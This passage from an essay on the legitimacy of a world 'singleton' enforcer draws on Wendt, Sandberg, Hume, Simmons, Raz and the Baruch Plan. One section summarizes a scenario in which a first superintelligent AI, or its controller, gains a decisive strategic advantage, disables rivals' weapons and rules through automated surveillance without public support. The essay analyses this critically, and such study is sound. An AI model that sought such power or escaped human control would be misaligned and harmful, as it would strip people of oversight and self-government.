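Wendt describes five stages. At first, states don't recognize each other. They then accept each other's sovereignty but still fight limited wars, later give up war, and then promise to defend each other. Every state can still withdraw from the system and rearm, though, and anyone whose safety depends on another state's goodwill lacks secure recognition. The fifth stage is a world state, which Wendt argues is the only way to make recognition enforceable. Great powers have the least reason to join, but Wendt expects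 them to change their minds as destructive weapons spread to small states and groups.

He guesses that the process will take 100 to 200 years. As evidence of a trend, he cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 when he wrote. He allows for setbacks but expects the process to resume after any that occur.

The main objection, made by Shannon (2005) in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, is that Wendt both neglects human agency and relies on it. Wendt leaves room for choice about the route and the timing, but his stages require people to respond to each failure by building something stronger. The instability of an arrangement doesn't guarantee that response, and people could instead retreat behind their borders.

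An even more serious problem for a protective singleton is that the process Wendt describes could be interrupted. He compares it to the growth of an embryo, which inevitably becomes an adult unless disease or death intervenes. In his account, the rivalry that pushes states together also makes their weapons more destructive. A sufficiently terrible war or an easily made weapon could end the process before there is a world state to prevent such a catastrophe. At best, his argument gives reasons to expect a world state if civilization survives long enough.

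Several other theorists doubt that a world state would work or be benign. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), Daniel Deudney, whose work on nuclear weapons Wendt uses, now rejects a top-down world state and prefers a federal system of mutual restraint. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr thought that without much deeper social unity, a world government would need authoritarian methods. Kenneth Waltz expected it to pursue its own organizational interests at the expense of states. Wendt's view makes this last worry plausible, since a collective person with its own goals may want things that its members do not.

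### Minds joined by technology

A world state's officials have to persuade, order or inform each other in words. Sandberg's 1990s essay *We, Borg* considers what would happen if technology let people share thoughts directly. He uses the word "borganism", after the Borg of *Star Trek*, for a group of formerly separate beings who have merged their wills into one collective mind, and calls its members units.

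Sandberg describes the links between units by their bandwidth, which covers both how much information passes and how deep in the mind it comes from. He estimates that speech and body language carry about 10 to 100 bits per second. The bundle of nerves between the two halves of a human brain could in theory carry about 10 billion, and he suggests that joining units into a single mind would probably take about that much. He sees no clear line between a close-knit group and a borganism. As bandwidth increases, people can share first their intentions, then the reasons behind them, and eventually the chains of thought that lead to a decision.

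Some writers prefer looser versions. In *Is a Human Borg-Mind Inevitable?*, Goertzel regards the Borg as an extreme invented for entertainment. He thinks it more likely that a "mindplex", his term for a mind made up of other minds that remain minds themselves, will emerge and push individual humans aside. In a co-written defence of the "hivemind society", John Danaher distinguishes rational unity, which is how far a group reasons and acts as one, from unity of experience. An enforcer mainly needs rational unity, because its members must agree on whom to arrest and shared experience wouldn't ensure that.

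The internal structure of a borganism matters because, if every unit is linked to every other, the number of links grows roughly with the square of the number of units. About a million units (2^20) would need some 550 billion links. Sandberg mentions a hypercube as an alternative, in which each unit has direct links to only log₂ *N* others, where *N* is the number of units. The same million units would then need 20 links each, or about 10 million in total, and messages would take at most 20 steps to arrive. A hierarchy would also save links, but the units at the top could become a bottleneck. Special coordinating units might decide who works with whom, or the units might settle it among themselves through something like a market.

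Coordinators would be an obvious target for anyone who wanted to capture the enforcer. Sandberg pays more attention to threats that spread between units. Ideas that are good at spreading, whether or not they are true or useful, would move through a borganism very quickly, and he compares some of them to computer viruses. He doubts that any defence would be perfect, partly because the borganism might produce harmful ideas by accident during normal thinking. Some units might also live off the work of the rest, although the network would make it easier to track what each unit was doing.

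A borganism that keeps its units in line may suppress disagreement and so fall into groupthink, in which a group stops questioning its own assumptions. Sandberg notes that the best remedy is often to let dissenting minorities present their views. He thinks a borganism might have an advantage over ordinary groups here, because if units could share the reasoning behind a view as well as the view itself, the others might find it easier to judge its merits. This seems plausible for an honest mistake in reasoning, but sharing reasoning would do less to expose a false assumption that every unit holds.

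If everyone on Earth belonged to a borganism, it might notice a plot as soon as somebody thought of it. But people inclined to plot would be the least likely to volunteer. Sandberg warns that unwilling units could be more trouble than they are worth unless the borganism erased their personalities, which would be a grave wrong. An enforcer made of volunteers would therefore have to police outsiders much as any other enforcer would. Sandberg considers it possible, though not inevitable, that a borganism would see only other borganisms as real inhabitants of the world, which would be an alarming attitude in an enforcer that polices individuals.

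Holding anyone to account would also be harder. Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, in *Merging Minds*, expect technologies that link brains to challenge existing ideas of agency and responsibility. A citizen wrongfully arrested under a world state can at least ask which official ordered the arrest, but if a merged mind ordered it, there may be no individual official to identify.

### Speed and shared errors

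A merged mind could react fastest. If each step in the million-unit hypercube took a tenth of a second, an alarm could reach every unit in two seconds. A world state would be slower whenever officials had to consult each other, and slower still if it depended on national armies, but it could give local officers standing orders for emergencies. Followers of a moral code could each refuse a suspicious customer on the spot, but a coordinated response would take them much longer because nobody would be in charge.

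The links that make a merged mind fast can also make its errors harder to correct. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of judging a case correctly. If their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right about 98% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, and adding more people won't help. Sandberg suggests that one person could grow into a borganism by copying themselves, since the copies would share values and probably work well together. The copies would also share blind spots, so they would tend to make the same mistakes.

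A world state has the best chance of correcting a shared error, because its members keep their own minds and can disagree in public. A court can overrule the police, and a scientist outside the government can show that a banned experiment is safe. This advantage would shrink if the state appointed only people who thought alike or punished those who objected. The moral code is bad at correcting errors even though its followers think separately, because anyone who acts on a correction risks being shunned.

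A merged mind could gain some of the world state's strengths by keeping its parts partly separate. Sandberg describes a borganism with one dense cluster of units for planning and another for carrying out the plans, joined by a narrower link. An enforcer could use a similar division for review, with a second cluster that received the evidence for an alarm but not the first cluster's conviction that the alarm was real. This review would take time, which would be harmless if the enforcer could hold a suspicious shipment for a day but dangerous if an attack might succeed within minutes.

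## Legitimacy when the system arises by accident or by force

A committee designing a singleton can ask people for permission first. But a singleton might also emerge without anyone choosing it, or one group might impose it on everyone else. In either case, the system would begin without a mandate, and people who had come to depend on its protection would have to decide whether it could ever gain a right to rule.

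### How a singleton could arise without a plan

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) considers scenarios in which the first superintelligent AI, or whoever controls it, gains a decisive strategic advantage by being first. The leader need not have aimed at dominance, because a modest lead matters more as progress speeds up. If the ability of AI systems doubled every year on some useful measure, a project six months ahead would have systems about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival's. If ability doubled every month, the same lead would make them 64 times as capable.

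Even a 64-fold lead is decisive only if its holder can turn it into power over others, for example by disabling the weapons they would use to retaliate. The holder might not know whether it could do this until a rival gave way. A laboratory might gain this power by luck, but it would still have to choose to use it to forbid things.

A singleton could also grow out of infrastructure that people gradually come to depend on. For example, a company might sell software for screening DNA orders. Insurers might start to require it, customs officers might refuse shipments that it hasn't cleared, and laboratories might dismiss their own screening staff. Eventually no government could switch the software off without halting the production of medicines, even though each step was sensible.

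Airlines, telephone networks and banks around the world now depend in this way on the Global Positioning System, which the American military built for its own use. But Russia, China and the European Union built their own satellite systems, so states can escape such dependence if they are willing to pay for a duplicate. The screening company would run a singleton only if duplicates were impossible or it could block them.

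The most familiar route is an emergency that never ends. Egypt declared a state of emergency after President Anwar Sadat was assassinated in 1981 and kept renewing it until 2012. After an attack with an easily made weapon, governments might give an agency sweeping powers to prevent another. Since nobody can un-invent the weapon, governments would never have an obvious time to take those powers back.

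The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought in *Of the Original Contract* that the earliest governments grew in a similar way. A chieftain who had probably gained his influence in war gave orders to meet particular needs. His help was useful, so he gave orders more and more often, until people obeyed out of habit.

### What people could complain about

If a group seizes control of the world, the people it killed, robbed or threatened have a complaint about how its rule began. They or their heirs may deserve compensation from those who profited, even if everyone agrees that the enforcer should stay. If the system arose by accident, there may be nobody to blame for how it began. The complaint is then that the operators now hold power nobody gave them and, once they realize this, are choosing to keep it.

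Many cases would combine accident and force. A laboratory that gains its lead innocently and then sabotages every competitor has taken power by force, even if it never had an army.

People could also complain about the risk they were exposed to. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If somebody builds a superintelligence that might destroy humanity, she shares the danger, so they argue that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits if all goes well. They also propose that policymakers consider compensating people for risks that others impose on them, especially when the harm would kill the victims and so couldn't be compensated afterwards. This would make the risk fairer, but she still wouldn't have agreed to it or to the rule of whoever won.

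### Whether fifty years of protection would create a right to rule

Suppose nobody authorized the enforcer, but over fifty years it has stopped several plots that would each have killed millions of people. Hume would not object to its origins, because he thought almost every government had begun in conquest or usurpation. He did not consider even England's celebrated revolution of 1688 a real exception, since a majority of seven hundred people decided it for nearly ten million. In his account, subjects first obey a new ruler out of fear. Later they consider the ruler's family rightful because it has held power for so long, and they don't think its right to rule depends on their consent.

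Habit explains why people obey, but Hume also argues that they should, because society could not survive without magistrates, and magistrates could do nothing if people ignored them. He thinks promises bind people for the same kind of reason, since trade and cooperation would collapse if nobody kept them. He therefore sees no point in basing the duty of obedience on a promise to obey. Hume calls consent the "best and most sacred" foundation of government where it exists, but thinks it has very seldom existed.

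This argument is strong when only an enforcer can prevent the destruction of civilization, but it supports having some enforcer more than keeping this one. Hume says that present possession counts for a great deal because revolutions cause such disorder, so the enforcer's claim would weaken if people found a safe way to replace it. Fifty years of rule would not guarantee acceptance either. Hume notes that the house of Lancaster ruled England for about sixty years, yet its rival's supporters seemed to increase every day.

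Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, argues that usefulness can't create a right to rule, however long a system has been useful. He says that justifying a state means showing that a state of its kind is morally acceptable and better than any feasible alternative without a state. Legitimacy is the exclusive right to impose duties on particular people, to have them comply and to coerce those who don't. Following John Locke, he argues that a state gets this right over a person only through its actual dealings with that person, which for Locke meant the person's free consent. Similarly, a business can't bill people who never asked for its services, even if it is efficient, generous and useful.

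On this view, the fifty years help to justify the enforcer but give it no more right to rule than it had on its first day. Simmons discusses a close parallel, a state that protects everybody but was imposed by force, with few or no consenting subjects. Under Robert Nozick's theory, which Simmons is examining, such a state would have no greater right to enforce justice than a group of its own subjects would. An accidental enforcer would be in the same position because it would also lack consent.

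The bomb-maker gains little from this, since Simmons thinks people must not harm others whether or not they live under a legitimate state. The enforcer would still have the right to stop an attack, as anyone would, but that right would not be exclusive, so it could not rightly suppress a second group that protected people just as carefully. This matters a great deal for a singleton, because it has to be able to defeat every rival.

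Simmons and Hume could agree that almost no government has had the consent of its people and still disagree about what follows. If legitimacy requires consent, Simmons can accept that almost no government is legitimate. Hume thought a theory with that consequence must be wrong, because he considered general opinion the only standard for settling moral questions. Simmons replies in effect that general opinion is unreliable here, since people often come to believe in the rights of those who simply hold irresistible power over them. People could easily make this mistake about an enforcer that nobody has been able to challenge for fifty years.

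Immanuel Kant offered a way to get from justification to legitimacy. As Simmons summarizes the argument, people make each other insecure just by living near each other without a common law, so each is obliged to join a civil society and obey its laws. Simmons answers that one person who stays outside an otherwise secure society poses only a minor threat. He adds that a duty to join some society doesn't show that anyone must obey the particular one they live in.

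Both answers are weaker when the state is a protective singleton. If one laboratory could end civilization, a scientist who refuses all oversight is more than a minor threat, and there is only one enforcer to join. But if the singleton suppressed all the other enforcers, their absence can hardly justify its authority.

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz defends what he calls the service conception, on which an authority earns its position by helping people do what they already have reason to do. *The Service Conception* restates two of his conditions. The first is that people conform better to the reasons that already apply to them if they follow the authority than if they don't. The second is that conforming to those reasons is more important, on the matter in question, than deciding for oneself. Neither condition concerns how the authority came to power.

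Every biologist, for example, already has reason not to start an epidemic. Suppose a biologist would be wrong about one in 1,000 experiments she believed to be safe, while the enforcer, which has records from every laboratory, would be wrong about one in 100,000. She would do better to follow its orders. A specialist who understood a particular germ better than the enforcer might have no reason to follow them, provided she could tell that she was the exception. The enforcer could therefore have authority over most biologists but not over her. It could also have authority over laboratory safety but not over marriage, even if it were a good judge of marriages.

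*The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur, 2024) treats Raz's account as a reply to Robert Wolff, who held that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. The reply has some force for the biologist, because deferring to a better judge of danger helps her achieve something she had reason to want anyway.

A common criticism of the service conception, which Raz himself takes up, is that political authority also requires a special bond between rulers and ruled, which might come from consent or from membership of a community. *Raz on Authority and Democracy* (Rondel 2012) argues that the account cannot fully explain the authority of democratic decisions, because that authority doesn't depend only on how sound the decisions are. If a machine that nobody chose gave orders as good as those of an elected council, the two conditions would apply equally to both.

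The differences are easiest to see in particular orders. The table shows how each view would probably treat three of them.

| The enforcer's order | Hume | Simmons | Raz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop building a weapon that could kill millions | Obey, because society needs somebody to enforce such bans | The builder must stop anyway, and the enforcer may intervene as anyone might | Obey, because the builder already has reason to stop |
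| Wear a tracking tag | Obey, if public safety depends on it | The enforcer has no right to insist, though refusing could still be wrong | Obey only if tags prevent serious harm and privacy isn't something to decide for oneself |
| Stop publishing criticism of the enforcer | Doubtful, since society can survive criticism | No duty to obey | No duty to obey, since skill at finding weapons isn't skill at judging politics |

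The tag is the hardest case for Simmons. He says that people may decline to join an arrangement that others need, provided it can succeed without them. Refusing to wear a tag might therefore be wrong if a single person without one could hide a fatal plot. Yet he also says that if an institution would fail without its unwilling participants, this is a reason to deny that it may force them to take part. A person could thus have a duty to wear the tag even though the enforcer had no right to put it on them.

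All three views give the enforcer some credit for the catastrophes it has prevented, so it matters whether it prevented any. Fifty years without a catastrophe is weak evidence that it did. If the risk without an enforcer had been 1% a year, there would have been a 60% chance of getting through those fifty years anyway (0.99^50). At 10% a year, the chance would have been only about one in 200. Nobody can observe the world without the enforcer, so outsiders would need to examine the plots it claims to have stopped and make sure it did not invent them.

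### Ratification by people who cannot leave

Simmons accepts that free and informed consent can plausibly give one party authority over another. People might therefore be able to ratify the enforcer afterwards, perhaps in a world referendum in its fiftieth year, but consent normally means little if they have no way to refuse.

Hume argued that a poor worker who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages does not consent to a government merely by staying in the country. He compared the worker to a man who remains on a ship because he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left, which does not amount to consenting to the captain's rule. A singleton's subjects would have even less choice than the worker, because there would be no foreign country to go to. A referendum wouldn't help if the enforcer intended to carry on whatever the result.

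A defender of ratification can reply that people need only the power to refuse, even if they can't leave. Passengers in mid-ocean can't get off the ship, but they can vote to replace the captain if the crew will respect the result. Similarly, a referendum would give the enforcer some legitimacy if a majority vote against the enforcer led to its replacement, and if voters could first hear its critics and examine its records.

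People can validly consent to an enforcer even if living without one would be dangerous. A patient who agrees to an operation because she would otherwise die has still agreed to it. Her agreement would count for less if the surgeon had closed every other hospital to make sure she came to him. An enforcer that arose by accident and left people free to develop alternatives would therefore be easier to ratify than one that had conquered its rivals. A conqueror could make its ratification more legitimate by letting people build and test a successor before they voted.

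This reply works better for humanity as a whole than for each person. If 90% of 6 billion voters approved, Simmons would still say that the enforcer had no authority over the 600 million who had not consented. Children and later generations would not have voted at all. Hume remarks that human generations overlap, unlike those of silkworms and butterflies, so a whole generation can never choose its government at once. If the age distribution stayed as it is today, about three-quarters of the people alive in the enforcer's fiftieth year would have been born under it. Repeated votes would give each generation a turn, but some people would lose every time.

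Hume can avoid the problem because he doesn't think authority needs ratification, and Raz can because his two conditions don't require a vote. Anyone who agrees with Simmons must accept that a world enforcer will almost certainly lack authority over some of its subjects. The enforcer might still be worth keeping, but the people running it could not treat disobedience as wrong in itself.

### Seizing control, preventing it and trusting the winner

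Whether people later ratify a singleton matters only if the world survives its founding. Bostrom warns that creating a singleton by force while opponents still have significant power could be costly and dangerous, and that trying to prevent one can be too. Suppose one nuclear-armed state is close to a decisive lead in AI. If it continues, a rival may attack while it still can. If the rival sabotages the project, the sabotage may start the same war or clear the way for a less careful group. If all such projects fail, everyone remains exposed to the weapons that a singleton might have controlled.

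Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it may be preferable to develop AI in a way that gives some actor a decisive strategic advantage, which the actor could hold in reserve and use to stabilize the world if a catastrophic failure of coordination became likely. It might do this by establishing a singleton or intensive global surveillance. But other states would have to trust this actor not to act early, and they might attack it before it had done anything.

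A group that builds an enforcer will probably say that it is for everyone. Outsiders can't check this without seeing how the system works, but the builders have a reason to hide that, because a competitor might copy it and finish first. Even sincere builders could make a fatal mistake that outside reviewers would have noticed.

The best reason for optimism is that a ruling group might be able to provide for everyone else with a tiny share of its wealth. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of its output could give every person an income of $40,000 a year. Even a group that cared only slightly about outsiders could then make them all prosperous. Whether it gave anything at all would matter more than how much it gave, because even 0.1% of a large enough economy might be plenty.

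Power is harder than wealth to share out after a group has gained control. Bostrom and colleagues point out that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of having no power. A group could make everyone rich and still leave them no say in how they lived.

It would also have less reason to fear them than earlier rulers had. In Hume's account, even the people who carry out a usurper's orders may want him to fall, and he is safe only because they don't know each other's intentions. Bostrom and colleagues note that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without support from the public or wider elites. If the guards were machines that obeyed the builders, outsiders would depend on the builders' goodwill, or on limits imposed before the system became too strong to challenge.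 Partly for this reason, timing matters. Bostrom thinks that a singleton created in advance could distribute benefits more fairly than one formed by a group that already had a decisive lead.

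## Legitimacy from a democratic decision

People could also vote on an enforcer before anyone builds it. The vote would answer the complaint that the operators took power, and voters could limit the system while they could still refuse it. But the organizers would first have to settle who votes, how large a majority the proposal needs, which powers it grants and how long they last, and each of these choices can change the result.

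### Counting states or counting people

International bodies usually give each state one vote. China and India together have about 35% of the world's population but only 2 of the 193 votes in the United Nations General Assembly.

Suppose the world had 100 states, ten with 500 million people each and ninety averaging about 33 million. If everyone in the small states wanted the enforcer and everyone in the large ones opposed it, the proposal would win 90% of the states but only 37.5% of the people.

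The count of voters and the count of states can give different results even when all states have the same population. In a vote of 100 such states, an enforcer could win with the support of only 26% of all voters, if 51% of the people in 51 states voted for it and nobody elsewhere did. It could also lose with 74% support, if everyone in 49 states and 49% of the people in the other 51 voted for it. The two counts differed in Switzerland in 2020, when a proposal on corporate liability won 50.7% of the national vote but failed because most cantons rejected it.

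Switzerland requires a majority of voters and a majority of cantons to change its constitution, and a world vote could similarly require majorities of both voters and states. This would protect individuals from a coalition of governments, and small states from a few populous ones. It would also make the enforcer easier to block, which could be more dangerous than blocking an ordinary bill because people might be left exposed to an easily made weapon. But voters could reconsider a refusal the following year if they survived, whereas they might never be able to remove an enforcer they had created by mistake.

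If the ban and the powers to enforce it are put to separate votes, 80% of voters might approve a ban on the weapon while 55% reject home inspections, leaving an authority that couldn't enforce the ban. A single vote on the whole package avoids this, but it lets the drafters attach unpopular powers to a popular ban. The drafters could instead offer two or three complete packages, such as one that allows monitoring only of materials and one that also allows monitoring of people.

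The length of the enforcer's mandate matters less than the default when it expires. If the enforcer closes after 20 years unless two-thirds of voters renew it, slightly more than a third can end it. If it continues unless two-thirds vote to close it, the same share can keep it running. With public support at 50%, the enforcer would close under the first rule and continue under the second.

### Who belongs to the deciding public

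The constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings remarked in the 1950s that the people cannot decide anything until somebody decides who the people are. A vote can't settle who they are, because the organizers would first need a list of voters.

In a community of 100 adults and 10 teenagers, the adults might oppose an enforcer by 52 to 48 while the teenagers favour it by 8 to 2. The enforcer would then lose if only adults voted but win by 56 to 54 if everyone did. A vote on whether to include the teenagers wouldn't settle the matter, since people who care mainly about the enforcer will choose the rule that favours their side. The adults alone would exclude the teenagers by 52 to 48, and the whole community would include them by 56 to 54.

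Political theorists have proposed giving a vote to everyone a decision affects, or to everyone who must obey it. These principles can produce very different electorates for a national law, but for a world enforcer both include almost everyone on Earth, which removes much of the difficulty of deciding who votes. The remaining questions are at what age people may vote and whether anyone should represent people not yet born.

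A vote by states would raise its own disputes over who can take part. Taiwan, for example, has about 23 million people but no seat in the United Nations. Counting individuals instead would avoid the question of whether Taiwan is a state, but someone would still have to run the poll in each place, and in a dictatorship they would falsify the results. The organizers would then have to either exclude the dictatorship's people from the decision or let its ruler decide their votes.

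A large margin makes these disputes less important. If 70 of the 100 adults favoured the enforcer and all ten teenagers opposed it, the enforcer would still have 64% support when everyone's vote was counted. Organizers could therefore count the votes under several plausible electorates and go ahead only if the proposal won under all of them. Somebody would have to choose which electorates were plausible, but fewer people would have reason to dispute the choice.

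### The Baruch Plan

The closest historical attempt at such a decision came in 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June, Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the American government, presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. He had adapted it from the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which a State Department committee had produced with help from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

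In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control. It would manage every plant that produced dangerous quantities of bomb material, and it alone could do research on atomic explosives. With a licence, nations could still run research reactors, make radioactive tracers and, to some extent, generate power.

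This monopoly would make violations easy to recognize. As the Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains, a national government would break the rules just by possessing a uranium enrichment plant, so inspectors would not have to guess how it intended to use the plant. But Baruch expected the line between dangerous and harmless work to move. He wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic research so that it could recognize misuse, and he wanted the treaty to allow revisions as science advanced.

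He proposed penalties for possessing a bomb or bomb material illegally, seizing the Authority's property, deliberately interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without its permission. He let the nations choose the penalties but wanted them to be as immediate and certain as possible.

Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five great powers could veto a punishment. Baruch wanted to remove the veto in atomic matters because it could protect a violator while the others debated. He estimated that another country might need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but only 12 months if it seized one of the Authority's plants, or less if it had also prepared in secret.

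Several prominent Americans thought he was fighting over the wrong thing. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, cite Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson, the commentator Walter Lippmann and Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace. Wallace argued that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to act against it, and even to declare war, despite a veto in the Security Council.

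If Wallace was right, the Authority would have been a singleton only if other great powers were able and willing to fight and defeat any state, including a great power, that seized its plants. In case they were not, the Acheson–Lilienthal report had proposed spreading the plants among countries so that no state would have a great advantage if the system collapsed. Baruch also wanted the dangerous activities distributed around the world. This made the plan less frightening to join, but it also put plants where more governments could seize them.

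### How the vote went and why the plan failed

The commission voted on 30 December 1946, with ten members in favor, none against, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In a newspaper report republished as *1946: Creating the Postwar World*, Peter Kihss (1946) described the result as a triumph for the American plan. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, accepted that inspectors could make routine decisions by majority but argued that removing the veto over punishments contradicted the Charter.

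The vote only sent a report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto, so the plan went no further. By early 1947 the plan no longer had any real chance of adoption, although token debate continued into 1948, according to the Department of Energy's *international control*, a page on the history of the American bomb project.

If the Authority had been created, its democratic mandate would have been weak. The vote was ten to none, but only 12 of the United Nations' 55 members took part. The British and French governments also ruled hundreds of millions of colonial subjects, most of whom had no vote in choosing them. No country held a public vote on the plan.

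Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to defeat the Baruch Plan. The plan would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources, while the Americans kept their bombs until a later stage. The Americans could have learned where the Soviet mines and laboratories were and then abandoned the agreement. More generally, inspections thorough enough to reassure one side could also show it what to attack on the other.

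The Soviets also expected to lose the votes. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised their delegation, thought that any controlling organization would probably be American in practice. A country can accept majority rule much more easily if it expects to win some of the votes.

A better voting rule probably would not have saved the Baruch Plan. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials wanted atomic bombs to offset the larger Soviet army. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the American government was negotiating only for propaganda. The Americans could not accept Gromyko's counterproposal, which would have destroyed all atomic weapons within three months and left each country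 to punish its own violators.

Some Americans later considered forcing the Soviets to agree. In a 1949 book, the military analyst George Eliot suggested giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or face American atomic attacks on its atomic facilities. A signature obtained this way might have completed the treaty, but it would have added almost nothing to the Authority's right to rule.

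### Safeguards that states can refuse

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, took over part of the Authority's intended role. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, calls it a weaker version because it mainly regulates and oversees nuclear activities instead of owning the materials. This was partly because controlling all the mines was no longer practical. By the 1950s, prospectors had found much more uranium than anyone expected in 1946.

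The agency inspects a country's nuclear sites under an agreement with its government. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires members without nuclear weapons to sign such agreements, and nearly every state has joined. But India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. Members can also leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. When the agency finds a violation, it can report the country to the Security Council, where the great powers still have their vetoes.

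Because these inspections require each state's consent, they have been much more widely accepted than the Baruch Plan was, but some of the governments that inspectors would most want to watch have not consented. A protective singleton could not let any state opt out.

### A standard for global institutions

Even unanimous consent by governments is a questionable source of legitimacy. A dictator can sign a treaty on behalf of people he oppresses, and a poor country may sign because it would suffer too much if left out. *The politics of legitimacy* (2010) describes a widespread view that international institutions have gained power faster than anyone has justified it, and that the consent of states is not enough to supply the missing justification.

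Buchanan and Keohane, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, look for a position between relying on state consent and demanding full democracy at the world level. They distinguish legitimacy from acceptance. Their standard, which *The politics of legitimacy* criticizes, has several parts:

- Democratic states must continue to consent to the institution.
- It must not persist in serious injustices, especially violations of basic human rights.
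- It must provide benefits that people could not get from a feasible alternative.
- Its conduct must match its declared goals and procedures.
- Outsiders must have enough reliable information to check all this, and be able to challenge the institution's goals as well as its performance.

A protective enforcer that had stopped real attacks would do well if judged by its benefits. The demand for information is harder to meet, because a full account of how the enforcer finds plotters would help them hide. The enforcer could give independent auditors access to its secrets and publish their conclusions, but the public would then have to trust the auditors.

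Continuing consent is the most difficult requirement. Buchanan and Keohane mention periodic reaffirmation of the founding treaties as one way to secure it. But if every democracy had to reaffirm, any one of them could shut down the enforcer for the whole world by refusing. If a majority were enough, the enforcer would keep monitoring the citizens of democracies that had refused. The standard fits an organization like the World Trade Organization better, because a member that withdraws its consent can leave. For a singleton, the standard is more useful for judging how the enforcer behaves than for showing that it may keep policing states that want to withdraw.

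### Kant against universal monarchy

In his 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*, Kant preferred separate states, even with the danger of war between them, to a universal monarchy in which one power had absorbed the rest. He expected laws to lose their force as a government's territory expanded, leading to a soulless despotism that would finally collapse into anarchy. He recommended a voluntary league of free states instead.

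A defender of a democratic enforcer can answer that Kant was describing a conqueror. A world vote could create an authority with a short list of powers and leave states to govern everything else. Distance is also less of an obstacle than it was in 1795, when an order could take months to cross an ocean.

But if modern communications let a world government enforce its laws everywhere, they also remove the weakness that Kant expected to bring a despotism down. The answer about limited powers depends on whether the limits would hold against the only agency able to enforce anything on a world scale. Kant's alternative, a voluntary league, would be little help against an easily made weapon, because it would have the same trouble with refusals and withdrawals as the present nuclear safeguards.

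### Whether one generation may bind the next

Even a unanimous vote would include only people alive at the time. In 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living. He used mortality tables to calculate that more than half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time.

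Madison replied that the living owe something to the dead for improvements they inherit, and that laws with fixed expiry dates would cause dangerous uncertainty. Later generations would likewise inherit an enforcer's protection as well as its restrictions, and governments might refuse to give up their own weapons for a system that could end at the next vote. Baruch similarly said that a country needs a guarantee of safety before it surrenders a winning weapon.

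A generation that rejects an enforcer may also limit its successors' choices. If a catastrophe follows, they will have far fewer than they would have had under the enforcer, and they may never exist. This is a good reason to protect them, but it doesn't give the founders a right to make their system permanent. The founders may have misjudged the danger, or their grandchildren may find a less intrusive defence.

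Renewal votes would respect those grandchildren's judgement at some risk to their safety. If voters decided every 20 years and had a 10% chance of refusing each time, the chance of at least one refusal within 200 years would be 65%. A refusal might be wise if the danger had passed. To reduce the harm from an unwise one, the founders could require the enforcer to keep working for five years after a refusal, while people build a replacement or vote again. This would still bind their successors, but only for those five years.

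### A minority with nowhere else to go

Democracies often impose laws on people who voted against them. Part of the usual defence is that the losers may win on another issue or, as a last resort, emigrate. Under a world enforcer, they would have nowhere to emigrate to. If the enforcer dealt only with dangerous technology, they would also have few other issues to win or bargain over.

A simple majority vote also doesn't measure how much people care. Suppose 60 people would each gain one unit of welfare from the extra security of universal cameras, and 40 people would each lose three units from being watched. The cameras would win by 60 to 40, even though the total loss of 120 units would be twice the total gain.

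The majority can reply that they have nowhere else to go either. If cameras are the only way to stop an attack that could kill everyone, a minority that blocks the cameras imposes a deadly risk on people who voted to avoid it. One side will be overruled in either case, so the lack of an exit doesn't by itself favour the minority. In the example, a large enough reduction in the risk of death would also outweigh the 120 units.

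This reply works only if the cameras are necessary and effective. If controls on a few scarce materials would make people almost as safe, the majority cannot use its fear of extinction to justify filming the minority at home. The burden would also have to be equal. A majority that voted to put cameras in every home, including officials' homes, would have a much better case than one that voted to put them only in the homes of a religious minority.

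Some communities that object to surveillance might instead agree to give up laboratory equipment and let inspectors check what crosses their borders, in return for privacy inside them. This could satisfy both sides as long as making a weapon required something the inspectors could find. If household goods were enough to make one, the community would have to accept surveillance unless the rest of the world was willing to live with the risk.

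### Public consent and advanced AI

Recent proposals to restrict advanced AI have handled consent very differently. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single institution with a worldwide monopoly on developing the most advanced AI. Like Baruch's Authority, it would combine a ban with a research monopoly. Member states would prohibit everyone else from training an AI system with more than a set amount of computation, and would monitor the chips needed for such training.

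The consortium would begin with a treaty, perhaps after the United States and a few other countries had adopted national bans. Hausenloy and colleagues want all countries to be able to join and share the benefits, but they don't require a public vote anywhere. States that stayed outside would face export controls on AI chips, so the consortium would affect their citizens without their agreement. Hausenloy and colleagues leave the political feasibility of the ban to others.

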